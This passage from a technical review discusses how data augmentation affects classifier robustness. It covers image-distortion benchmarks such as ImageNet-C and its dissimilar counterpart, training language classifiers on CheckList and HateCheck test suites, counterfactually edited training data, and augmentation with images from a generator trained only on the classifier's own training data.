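The average is over a fixed sample of pictures, 100 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Two transformations count as similar if they change the classifier's internal description of a picture in similar ways, even if they change the pixels quite differently.

The next step was to compare a whole augmentation scheme, which produces many different transformations, with one test distortion. Comparing their averages works badly. Mintun and colleagues trained models on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A few similar examples were enough. Their measure, the minimal sample distance, therefore uses only the closest match:

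d(pₐ, p_c) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

A is a sample of transformations from the augmentation scheme pₐ, and E[f(c)] is the average position of the test distortion p_c. In the main experiment, A contained 100,000 transformations, and E[f(c)] was averaged over 100 random instances of the distortion. A scheme gets a small distance if even one of its sampled transformations is close to that average.

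### Testing 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues took nine basic transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and used every subset as an augmentation scheme, giving 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a model with each scheme, measured its error on the 15 distortions in CIFAR-10-C, and compared the error with the scheme's minimal sample distance from each distortion.

The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the schemes in the same order and 0 if the rankings show no tendency to agree. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions, so schemes that came closer to a distortion generally had lower error on it. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.27 for brightness. Measuring distances with a different network gave a similar pattern.

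Variety could explain part of this correlation. A scheme with more basic transformations has more chances of producing a close match, but it also trains the model on more varied pictures, which might help for other reasons. Another experiment in the same paper controls for the number of transformations. The researchers drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, ranked them by their closeness to the test distortions, and trained models on subsets of different sizes. Training on about 100 of the closest outperformed the full AugMix scheme, though the gain from choosing close ones was only about 1 percentage point. Choosing the most distant ones reduced accuracy by around 5 points. The most distant transformations may also have been less varied, so the control is imperfect, but similarity accounts for much of the effect.

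The measure also shows that the usual names for distortions can be misleading. Frosted-glass blur is classed as a blur, but it shuffles nearby pixels, and for the published augmentation methods it behaved more like noise. A developer who trained with noise and treated this blur as an unseen type of distortion would overestimate how far the robustness extended.

### A second benchmark of dissimilar distortions

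If similarity drives the gains, they should shrink on distortions that don't resemble the first 15. Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 new distortions from image filters and noise patterns available online, including warps, blurs, colour changes and patterns that hide parts of the picture. They assembled many candidate sets of ten on which an ordinarily trained model had about the same average error as on ImageNet-C. For each set, they measured how far its distortions were from the nearest ones in ImageNet-C, and kept the ten distortions that contributed most to this distance.

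The result is ImageNet-C̄, with a bar over the C. They fixed the selection method before looking at results for any augmentation scheme, so they did not choose distortions to make particular methods fail. The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50 models, with the reduction from ordinary training in brackets. Unlike the mCE, these rates are not divided by AlexNet's. Stylized-ImageNet repaints training pictures in the style of other images, and DeepAugment alters them by transforming the internal features of an image-to-image network.

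| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% (3.1 points) | 55.7% (2.0 points) |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% (5.7 points) | 55.8% (1.9 points) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% (8.8 points) | 56.6% (1.1 points) |
| AugMix | 49.2% (8.9 points) | 52.4% (5.3 points) |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% (17.1 points) | 48.3% (9.4 points) |

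Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar set AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. A developer who compared them only by ImageNet-C score would miss this difference.

Ordinary training gives about the same error on the dissimilar set as on ImageNet-C, so the dissimilar set isn't simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, including a vision transformer and a network trained on a huge collection of loosely labelled pictures. Three had lower error on the dissimilar set than on ImageNet-C, one had equal error on both, and one had about a point more error on the dissimilar set.

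Augmentation sometimes caused harm, which an average can hide. On the small-picture version of the dissimilar set, Patch Gaussian reduced average error over ten distortions from 27.1% to 23.8%, but raised error on transverse chromatic aberration from 42.9% to 59.5%. This distortion imitates a lens fault that separates colours along edges.

Much of the remaining benefit also depended on two of the ten distortions, "blue noise sample" and "checkerboard". Without them, the average error is 57.4% with ordinary training, 57.3% with AutoAugment and 57.2% with Patch Gaussian, so the gains from AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian almost disappear. AugMix still reaches 54.3%. Mintun and colleagues chose these two distortions after seeing the results, and leaving out a different pair could have preserved more of either method's gain. The case for excluding blue noise is stronger. They note that it is conceptually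 similar to impulse noise and that the large distance their measure assigns to it may be a mistake. Blue noise accounts for about three-quarters of Patch Gaussian's gain on the ten distortions.

### Why broad augmentation still helped

Every method in the table still beat ordinary training on the dissimilar set. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the average error by more than 9 points, or by about 7.6 points if blue noise and checkerboard are excluded. The gain was very uneven, with a reduction of 31 points on single-frequency noise and none on checkerboard. But even an uneven gain is useful to someone who doesn't know which distortions will appear in a model's inputs.

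A broad scheme covers many kinds of change, so a new distortion is more likely to resemble one of them. The mixture experiment suggests that this breadth does little harm, because impulse noise needed only a tiny share of the training set. Full AugMix produces about 5 million distinct transformations during a training run, but a random selection of about 1,000 worked just as well. Adding a few transformations similar to the test distortions lowered error much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it.

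This does not necessarily contradict the failure of salt-and-pepper training on uniform noise. The two noises look alike to people but may lie far apart in a network's feature space, and Geirhos and colleagues trained their network on one distortion rather than a broad mixture. Transfer between distortions depends on what the network responds to, which people cannot reliably judge by looking at the images.

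It is not inherently a problem for training images to resemble test images. If motion blur will often affect a delivery robot's camera images, training on overlaid shifted pictures is sensible preparation, and a better score on motion blur is a real improvement. But that score is not evidence of robustness to distortions in general, or to naturally degraded photographs.

### Splitting the transformations as well as the pictures

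Mintun and colleagues suggest treating robustness to distortions as a second learning problem on top of classification, with the augmentations as its training set and the test distortions as its test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of distortion and several augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic transformations. A developer who tries many schemes and keeps the best can therefore easily overfit to the distortions, even if the pictures are new to the model.

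They propose dividing the transformations into training, validation and test groups, as developers already do with the pictures. The groups must not resemble each other. By this standard, the four tuning distortions that came with ImageNet-C are a poor validation group because they closely resemble the 15 test distortions. Tuning on speckle noise, for example, is likely to favour methods that also do well on the benchmark's three kinds of noise.

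Distortions have to be split between training and test sets by measured similarity as well as by name. A scheme that overlays shifted copies of an image belongs with motion blur, and noise belongs with frosted-glass blur. The minimal sample distance can flag such pairs, but it gives weak results for brightness and apparently gets blue noise wrong, so someone should also look at the images. Rule-based edits to text can be split the same way.

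Withholding a family of distortions for testing means the model can't learn from it. A developer with few families could withhold each one in turn, train a separate model each time, and test that model on the withheld family. The average result would estimate how well models trained this way perform on an unfamiliar family. The developer could then train the final model on all the families, but there would be no unseen family left to test it on directly.

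### Stylised synthetic images

Researchers have since used the dissimilar distortions to test newer methods. In December 2025, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues combined generated images with style transfer, which gives a picture the colours and textures of a painting (*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*). They tested on both the standard and the dissimilar distortions, but only with small pictures.

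Their method draws on a pool of a million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In each epoch, it replaces part of the real training data with these images, so the number of training images stays the same. It then restyles some of the real and generated pictures using 1,000 paintings. A network encodes both a picture c and a painting s as numerical features, and the method adjusts the picture's features as follows:

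AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel. After this step, the picture's features have the painting's means and standard deviations but keep much of their own spatial arrangement. A second network turns them back into an image. The method then applies TrivialAugment, which selects simple geometric and colour transformations at random.

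Siedel and colleagues suspect that generated images have unrealistic textures, and that restyling helps by replacing these while keeping the shapes. Restyling worsened the images' Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how closely generated images match real ones, where lower is better. On CIFAR-100, the distance rose from 3.3 to between 9.6 and 13.1 at the restyling rates that gave the best accuracy and robustness. Generated images can therefore be useful for training even when they don't closely match real ones.

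The table shows percentage-point gains in accuracy over ordinary training. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each method, so small differences mean little.

| Data set and method | Standard distortions | Dissimilar distortions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, generated images only | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment only | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10, full method | 19.8 | 15.6 |
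| CIFAR-100, generated images only | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment only | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, full method | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| TinyImageNet, generated images only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| TinyImageNet, TrivialAugment only | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| TinyImageNet, full method | 24.6 | 13.7 |

The full method keeps between 56% and 79% of its gain on the dissimilar distortions, much as AugMix did. Generated images on their own help at least as much on the dissimilar distortions as on the standard ones. This fits Mintun and colleagues' explanation, since undistorted generated images don't particularly resemble either set. TrivialAugment applies distortions, and its gain is smaller on the dissimilar distortions for all three data sets.

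On dissimilar distortions, the new method clearly beat the best rule-based combination only on TinyImageNet, where it classified 44.7% of the distorted pictures correctly, against 40.4%. The two tied at 86.1% on CIFAR-10, and the new method was slightly behind on CIFAR-100, at 61.6% against 62.5%. Adding more rule-based augmentation to the new method put it ahead on both CIFAR datasets, but by less than a percentage point.

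The TinyImageNet result may also have a cause other than style transfer. The generator for that data set was trained on ImageNet, which is much larger, so it may have added outside information. Generated images alone raised accuracy on clean TinyImageNet pictures from 62.0% to 73.4%.

Siedel and colleagues also tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which is closer to how developers now build classifiers. After ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, its accuracy was 54.6% on the standard distortions and 56.0% on the dissimilar ones. The full method raised these figures by 7.4 and 3.4 points. The gains were smaller than for networks trained from scratch, and the gain on the dissimilar distortions was again less than half the gain on the standard ones.

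They tuned the method for the best average of accuracy and robustness on a validation portion of the training pictures, but they don't specify which distortions they used to measure robustness at that stage. If they used the standard 15, those distortions had already influenced development before the final test, even though the test pictures were new. They also don't say whether they removed the TrivialAugment operations that overlap with the benchmark, such as contrast and brightness changes. Tuning on the standard distortions or keeping the overlapping operations could inflate the standard scores, so the results on the dissimilar distortions are a better guide to how the method would handle an unfamiliar change.

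## Training language classifiers on behavioural tests and edited examples

Researchers have studied whether training a language classifier on one kind of change to text prepares it for other kinds, a question that also arises with image distortions. They have trained classifiers on test suites that other researchers had built for evaluation, and on real examples that people had edited just enough to change the correct label. Scores usually rose on new examples of the same kind, but the gains on other kinds depended heavily on the task.

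### Turning CheckList's tests into training data

CheckList, the testing method from *Beyond Accuracy*, arranges tests in a grid. The rows are language capabilities, such as negation or handling names, and the columns are its three types of test. Testers can fill much of the grid with templates such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", which expands into many sentences like "I didn't love the food".

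These simple sentences exposed failures that ordinary test sets had missed. After fine-tuning (further training) on film reviews, BERT, a small pretrained language model from 2018, correctly classified 91.5% of the validation sentences that contained a negation. But it failed 84.8% of CheckList cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should count as positive or neutral. Commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed 90% to 100% of these cases in late 2019.

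Microsoft's team found many previously unknown bugs in its service during a five-hour CheckList session and planned to fix them in the next version. CheckList doesn't include a method for fixing bugs, but one obvious option is to train the model on similar tests. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) defines a training loss for each test type. In the table, p and q are the model's class probabilities on the original and edited text, respectively.

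| Test type | Example | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I despised that aircraft" is negative | −log p(correct label) |
| Invariance | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the prediction | −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ |
| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame." should not make the prediction more positive | −log(1 − ε), where ε = max(0, q(positive) − p(positive)) |

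Suppose a model gives a tweet a 30% chance of being positive, and adding "You are lame." raises this to 50%. Then ε is 0.2 and the loss is about 0.22. If the chance falls or stays the same, the loss is zero.

The invariance loss is zero only when the model is certain of both answers and they agree. Like AugMix's consistency term, it has to be combined with labelled examples, because a model that gives every text the same answer with certainty also has zero loss.

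Sentiment models learned very little from the directional tests. Their average confidence was already 97%, so an added phrase rarely produced much loss. A model that is almost certain also cannot fail a test that only requires its confidence not to increase.

### Withholding parts of HateCheck

HateCheck is a suite of 3,728 short texts for testing hate-speech detectors. It tests 29 specific behaviours, called functionalities, such as recognising that "I really can't stand cauliflower" is not hate speech. These fall into 11 classes, such as negation and spelling variations, and the texts refer to seven protected groups.

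In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on one of two collections of labelled tweets and then on part of HateCheck. They repeated the second step 29 times, leaving out a different functionality each time, and did the same with the 11 classes and the seven groups. This is the text equivalent of withholding a family of image distortions.

Training on HateCheck produced statistically significant gains in accuracy on withheld functionalities and withheld groups. The gain was larger for groups, probably because HateCheck inserts different group names into the same sentences. Accuracy on withheld classes fell slightly, which Luz de Araujo and Roth mention in their abstract, but the fall was not significant for either collection of tweets (p = 0.72 and p = 0.17). The safest reading is that training on some classes did not detectably help with others.

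Luz de Araujo and Roth split the withheld cases between the validation and test sets, and used the validation set to choose the learning rate and other settings. The model never trained on a withheld functionality, but examples of it influenced those settings, so the scores may be slightly too high.

Performance on ordinary tweets fell significantly after training on HateCheck. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship to study, with a space between every letter. BERT gave it a 98.5% chance of being harmless before the training and only 1.4% afterwards. HateCheck's texts with added spaces are all hateful, because they test whether a model can detect disguised hate speech. The model had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate.

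The suite also overrepresents hate speech. About 69% of its cases are hateful, compared with 5.8% and 5.0% of the tweets in the two collections. Luz de Araujo and Roth weighted the labels during training to offset such imbalances, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

### Three tasks and four ways to train

In 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth extended this method to CheckList's published suites and named it BELUGA. They studied three tasks:

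- **Sentiment analysis.** The model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The suite consists largely of texts about airlines.
- **Paraphrase identification.** The model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.
- **Reading comprehension.** The model marks the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. Exact-match accuracy is the share of its answers that match a reference answer exactly.

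They compared ordinary training with three ways of adding the suite: training BERT on ordinary data and then on the suite alone, training it on a mixture of both from the start, and training it on ordinary data and then on the mixture. They tried each of the three ways alone and with each of seven techniques that might improve generalisation, which gave 24 combinations per task.

To measure transfer, they withheld one functionality, class or test type at a time, trained on the rest, and recorded the pass rate on the withheld part. They also measured the pass rate on new cases from functionalities in the training data.

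A model can pass the suite and still be useless on ordinary inputs, so they combined the two results in a harmonic mean:

G = 2 · s_T · s_o / (s_T + s_o)

Here s_T is the average pass rate and s_o is the score on ordinary test data. Their harmonic mean, G, stays close to the lower of the two. A model with a 90% pass rate and 4% ordinary accuracy gets a G of about 7.7%, whereas the simple average would be 47%.

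The table shows the results of plain training. The "ordinary score" is accuracy for the first two tasks and exact match for reading comprehension. The other columns show G as a percentage.

| Task and training data | Ordinary score | Covered | Functionality withheld | Class withheld | Test type withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: ordinary only | 91.74 | 72.94 | 72.94 | 72.94 | 72.94 |
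| Sentiment: ordinary, then suite | 82.34 | 90.31 | 86.58 | 80.95 | 65.98 |
| Sentiment: mixture | 91.28 | 94.15 | 90.97 | 80.07 | 71.81 |
| Sentiment: ordinary, then mixture | 90.83 | 93.92 | 90.04 | 80.35 | 71.93 |
| Paraphrase: ordinary only | 91.28 | 74.70 | 74.70 | 74.70 | 74.70 |
| Paraphrase: ordinary, then suite | 89.36 | 93.29 | 80.05 | 75.75 | 73.72 |
| Paraphrase: mixture | 91.87 | 93.98 | 77.93 | 72.63 | 75.23 |
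| Paraphrase: ordinary, then mixture | 91.79 | 94.25 | 79.16 | 75.89 | 75.27 |
| Reading: ordinary only | 84.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 | 67.58 |
| Reading: ordinary, then suite | 3.82 | 7.33 | 7.04 | 6.86 | 6.60 |
| Reading: mixture | 85.45 | 91.35 | 66.54 | 64.40 | 63.12 |
| Reading: ordinary, then mixture | 83.41 | 89.82 | 68.17 | 63.54 | 62.94 |

In reading comprehension, training on the mixture raised G from 67.58 to 91.35 on covered functionalities but left it at 66.54 on withheld ones. The formula implies that the pass rate rose from about 56% to 98% on covered functionalities but was only about 54% on withheld ones. A developer who tested only new cases of covered functionalities would conclude that the model could pass almost the whole suite.

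### How a model can pass the suite and fail the task

Fine-tuning on the reading suite alone cut exact-match accuracy from 84.58% to 3.82%, although the model passed roughly 90% of the covered tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that some models trained this way answered the minimum functionality tests almost perfectly, but on ordinary questions and invariance tests they always gave the first word, a full stop or nothing at all.

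How the suite was built helps explain this. Its invariance tests are altered versions of the ordinary Wikipedia passages, and a model passes them by giving the same answer before and after the change. Its labelled tests use short template sentences about invented people. A model could therefore reach a low loss by answering correctly when the text looked like a template and giving a fixed answer when it looked like Wikipedia.

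Luz de Araujo and Roth had chosen the training settings by performance on the suite's validation cases, so a collapse on ordinary questions did not count against a setting. Exact match on those questions fell below 4% with five of the eight training methods but stayed above 83% with the other three. Adding ordinary data to the mix also prevented the collapse under plain training.

A similar failure appeared in sentiment analysis when they fine-tuned a model on invariance and directional tests but withheld the labelled ones. The model learned to give almost the same answer to every text of a given style. It classified 95% of ordinary film reviews as negative, although only 47% were, and classified 0.3% of the withheld labelled tests as negative.

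### Why sentiment models gained more

Sentiment analysis gave the best evidence that training on a suite can improve performance on behaviours the suite doesn't cover. Of the 24 combinations, 22 significantly improved G on withheld functionalities, by up to 18.44 points, and 20 improved it on withheld classes, by up to 12.84 points. Plain training on the mixture raised the pass rate on withheld functionalities from about 61% to 91%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

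Gains were smaller on the other tasks. In paraphrase identification, the largest gain was 6.91 points on withheld functionalities and 2.19 on withheld classes. Only seven combinations improved significantly on withheld classes. In reading comprehension, a third of the combinations improved significantly on withheld functionalities, by up to 4.70 points, but none did on withheld classes.

Part of the sentiment gain may come from learning to predict a neutral label. The film reviews have only positive and negative labels, whereas the suite also includes neutral sentences. In the original CheckList tests, BERT failed 94.6% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". Luz de Araujo and Roth counted a prediction as neutral if its probability of being positive lay between one third and two thirds, and they trained the model to give such probabilities. A model that learns this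 from one functionality can use it in several others. This helps someone who needs a neutral category, but it doesn't show that the model handles negation any better.

Paraphrase identification poses a different problem because some functionalities look alike but need opposite answers. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?". A model trained on the dating questions but not the lying ones may learn that swapping two names never changes the meaning. It then does worse on the withheld lying questions than if it had trained on neither.

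In reading comprehension, some skills transferred only between closely related kinds of question. Most training methods improved on questions about possessive pronouns if the suite still included questions about personal pronouns and about "the former" and "the latter". Far fewer improved when the suite left out this whole class of questions. In every task, the average G over all training methods fell as Luz de Araujo and Roth withheld larger units, from functionalities to classes to test types.

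Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with current methods. For developers who still want to try it, their results support keeping ordinary data in the mixture and judging the result on withheld classes. Further training an ordinary model on the mixture gave the most consistent results, but across the eight methods it lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.43 points in sentiment analysis, 0.50 in paraphrase identification and 1.73 in reading comprehension.

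### Editing a review to reverse its label

Templates produce stilted sentences, so some researchers have asked people to edit real texts instead. In counterfactual augmentation, a person edits a text just enough to change its correct label, and the developer adds the edited version to the training set.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers $0.65 per edit to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes to edit. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

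The purpose of the edits was to stop classifiers from relying on words that merely tend to accompany one label. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. Editors had no reason to remove these words, so an edited negative review of a horror film usually still contained "horror" but now praised the film. In the combined set, the word appeared about equally often with both labels, so it no longer predicted either.

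Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on two datasets of about 3,400 reviews each. One contained 1,707 original reviews and their edited versions, and the other contained only original reviews. They tested the classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, none of which were used in training. The classifiers trained with edited reviews did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The table gives BERT's accuracy, including on the film reviews.

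| Test data | Original and edited reviews | Same number of original reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Edited film reviews | 95.1% | 86.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Tweets | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.4% | 85.3% |

The gain on edited film reviews is weak evidence because those reviews came from the same editing process as the training data. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are much stronger evidence. The equal-size comparison also rules out that the classifier improved because it had more examples.

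Kaushik and colleagues also added the 1,707 edited reviews to a larger set of 19,000 originals, a more realistic setup for a developer who already has plenty of ordinary data. BERT's accuracy stayed at 93.2% on original reviews and rose from 88.3% to 93.9% on edited ones. They did not report results on the outside reviews for this larger set.

### An equal amount of ordinary data

The same method worked less well for natural language inference, where a model classifies whether the first of two sentences supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, a first sentence that places students in a lecture hall supports "Students are indoors". An editor can turn this into a contradiction by changing the location in the first sentence to a soccer field.

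Kaushik and colleagues collected 6,664 edited training pairs for this task from about 1,700 originals. BERT trained on the edited and original pairs together, roughly 8,300 in all, scored 67.1% on edited pairs, while BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs scored 55.4%. On ordinary pairs, the model trained with edits did worse, scoring 73.5% against 77.8%. The researchers did not test these models on text from other sources.

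Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text, separately on three sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. To reduce the effect of chance, they drew five samples of ordinary pairs and repeated each training run 20 times with different settings. They tested the models on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with texts from ten varied sources.

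The edited set beat the 1,700 originals alone on MNLI, but did no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. Without the equal-size comparison, a developer could have credited the editing method with a gain that came from having almost five times as many examples.

Minimal edits also repeat most of the original text, so the model trains on less varied language. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals. Huang and colleagues argue that if writing a new example takes about as long as editing one, paying for edits has no obvious advantage for training, though they still consider edited examples valuable as tests.

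In one set of challenge examples, the second sentence ended with "and false is not true", which adds a negation without changing the meaning. RoBERTa did worse on these examples after training on the edited set than after training on either of the other sets. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negation words and the "contradiction" label.

### Edits that leave other clues untouched

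Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for both results. Editing weakens the influence of every feature that the editor leaves alone, including features that matter. Suppose u is the value of some unedited feature and the label y is either 1 or −1. The original example and its edited version have the same u but opposite labels, so together they contribute

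u · y + u · (−y) = 0

to the relationship between that feature and the label. This removes the misleading influence of a word like "horror", but it does the same to any useful feature outside the edit.

For example, a picture caption mentions two children eating pizza. An editor can make the sentence "The two children are eating" contradict the caption by changing "eating" to "drinking". The model learns from this pair that the verb matters. But "two" appears with both labels, so the model doesn't learn from the pair that changing "two" to "three" would also make the sentence false.

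Joshi and He analysed a linear model trained on edited examples. If editors change all the features that determine the label, the model learns to ignore the misleading features. If they change only some, the model also learns to ignore the useful features that the editors left unchanged. When the edited features carry too little of the useful information, the model has a larger error than if it had trained on no edited examples.

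They then looked for this effect in the inference data by sorting the edits into types. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and the baseline set had a similar number of ordinary pairs. All the test sets contained only edited pairs. The table shows RoBERTa's average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Training data | Word swapped | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
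|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word swaps improved accuracy on new word swaps by 4.5 points but reduced it on all five other types. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Models did worse than the baseline in 11 of the 15 tests on a type of edit they hadn't been trained on. Phrase replacements transferred best, probably because they are a broad category that overlaps with word swaps.

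The pattern was much weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Models trained partly on one type of edit beat the baseline in 10 of 12 tests on types they hadn't been trained on. These training sets contained only 683 edits among 9,427 examples, so the models could still learn from ordinary questions about features that the edits didn't change. The smaller share of edits may not explain the weaker pattern, though, because the task was also different.

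When Joshi and He held the number of inference pairs at 1,400, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. But collecting more edits from the same workers did not seem to add enough new types. Edited data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than ordinary data with fewer than about 2,000 examples, but lower accuracy in larger sets. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues, who found no advantage from edited data with 8,300 examples.

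Their results also support Huang and colleagues' suspicion about negation. Although the editors weakened some misleading clues, they strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Among pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, contradictions made up a larger share in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI examples that contained such a word but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

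This problem may have affected the film reviews much less because they are long. Changing one word can be enough to contradict a short caption, but a glowing review usually praises the plot, the acting and the ending separately, so an editor has to change many phrases to reverse its verdict coherently. Each edited review therefore changes more of the features that determine the label, which is when Joshi and He's model predicts a benefit.

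### Edits written by language models

If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones might help. Joshi and He suggested having a generator propose them and people check the labels. *DISCO* (2022) tested edits written by GPT-3, a much larger language model than BERT. Adding them to a subset of the ordinary inference data improved accuracy on most of the robustness test sets.

That subset consisted of examples that are ambiguous for a model, which earlier work had suggested are especially good for robustness. Isolating the effect of the edits therefore requires comparing against the same subset plus an equal number of ordinary examples. GPT-3's edits could also introduce knowledge and errors from its own training data.

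Researchers now also use language models to write behavioural tests. *AutoTestForge* (2025) describes two such systems, TestAug and SYNTHEVAL, as attempts to make testing more comprehensive. If one language model writes both the training edits and the tests, the two sets may share phrasings that the model produces often, even when the tests cover a functionality that the developer left out of the training edits. Having people or an unrelated model write those tests would reduce this risk.

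The training experiments with BERT and RoBERTa give limited guidance about today's large language models. Joshi and He found that edited data raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. A model with better pretraining may already have learned much of what the edits could add. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are tiny by current standards.

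A large model fine-tuned on a narrow suite could still learn shortcuts like the one about spaced-out letters, because they would fit the training data in the same way. Its broader pretraining might make this less likely, or help it keep its other abilities. Testing this would require the same controls at a larger scale: an equal number of ordinary examples, a check of ordinary accuracy, and whole classes of behaviour withheld from fine-tuning. The withheld tests would also have to be new, since published suites may already be in a large model's pretraining data.

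## Adding images from a generator trained on the same data

If an image generator was pretrained on web pictures, any gain may come from that outside data, as with GPT-3's edits. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) avoided this problem by training each generator only on the classifier's own training images. It then measured how adding generated images to the training set changed the classifier's accuracy.

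### Keeping outside data out

Kua and Song used six sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST). The training sets range from 6,306 images of skin lesions to 54,000 images of digits.

They trained four generators on each set. One is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it, and makes new images by decoding random numbers. The other three, DDPM, VP-SDE and flow matching, turn random noise into an image in many small steps. The four classifiers were two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-V2, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin-T. All of them started from random weights, so they used no information from pretraining.

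Kua and Song varied the mixing ratio α, the number of generated images per real image, from 0.2 to 8. At α = 8, the classifier trained on 45,000 real CIFAR images and 360,000 generated ones. When they reduced the number of real images, they also retrained the generators on the smaller set, because a generator trained on the full set could have passed on information from the removed images. They chose the best version of each classifier using real validation images and used the test set once per run. Each accuracy is an average over three classifier runs, but they trained each generator only once per set of real images, so some differences between generators may be due to chance.

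By the earlier argument about mutual information, any gain must come either from assumptions built into the generator's design or from the generated images helping the classifier make better use of its training set. Kua and Song note that their experiments cannot separate these two effects.

These studies measured accuracy on ordinary test sets. A classifier that improves from 85% to 89% on unaltered images may still fail as often as before on foggy or blurred ones. Generated images can also improve resistance to adversarial perturbations, which ordinary accuracy does not measure.

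### The parts of the risk bound

Kua and Song explain their results with a mathematical limit on the classifier's error, which they derive from an earlier theorem by Zheng and colleagues. A classifier's risk is its average loss on new real examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The classifier's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk that any classifier of the same kind could reach.

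Let n be the number of real training images, M the largest possible loss, P the distribution of real labelled images and G the generator's distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most the sum of the following terms, up to constant factors.

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 2α/(1+α) · M · d_TV(P, G) | The cost of training on images that differ from real ones |
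| Sample size | M · √(log(1/δ) / ((1+α)n)) | Error from having a limited number of examples |
| Stability | β · [√(αn · log(1/δ)) + (log n + α log(αn)) · log(1/δ)] / (1+α) | How much one training example can affect the classifier |
| Dependence | M · T · log n · log(1/δ) / (1+α) | How much one real image can affect the generator |
| Training error | R̂ | The classifier's average loss on the images it trained on |

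In the mismatch term, d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions:

d_TV(P, G) = sup over A of |P(A) − G(A)|

The distance between the generator's distribution and the real one is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If 5% of the generator's images show a five-legged cat and real photographs never do, the distance is at least 0.05.

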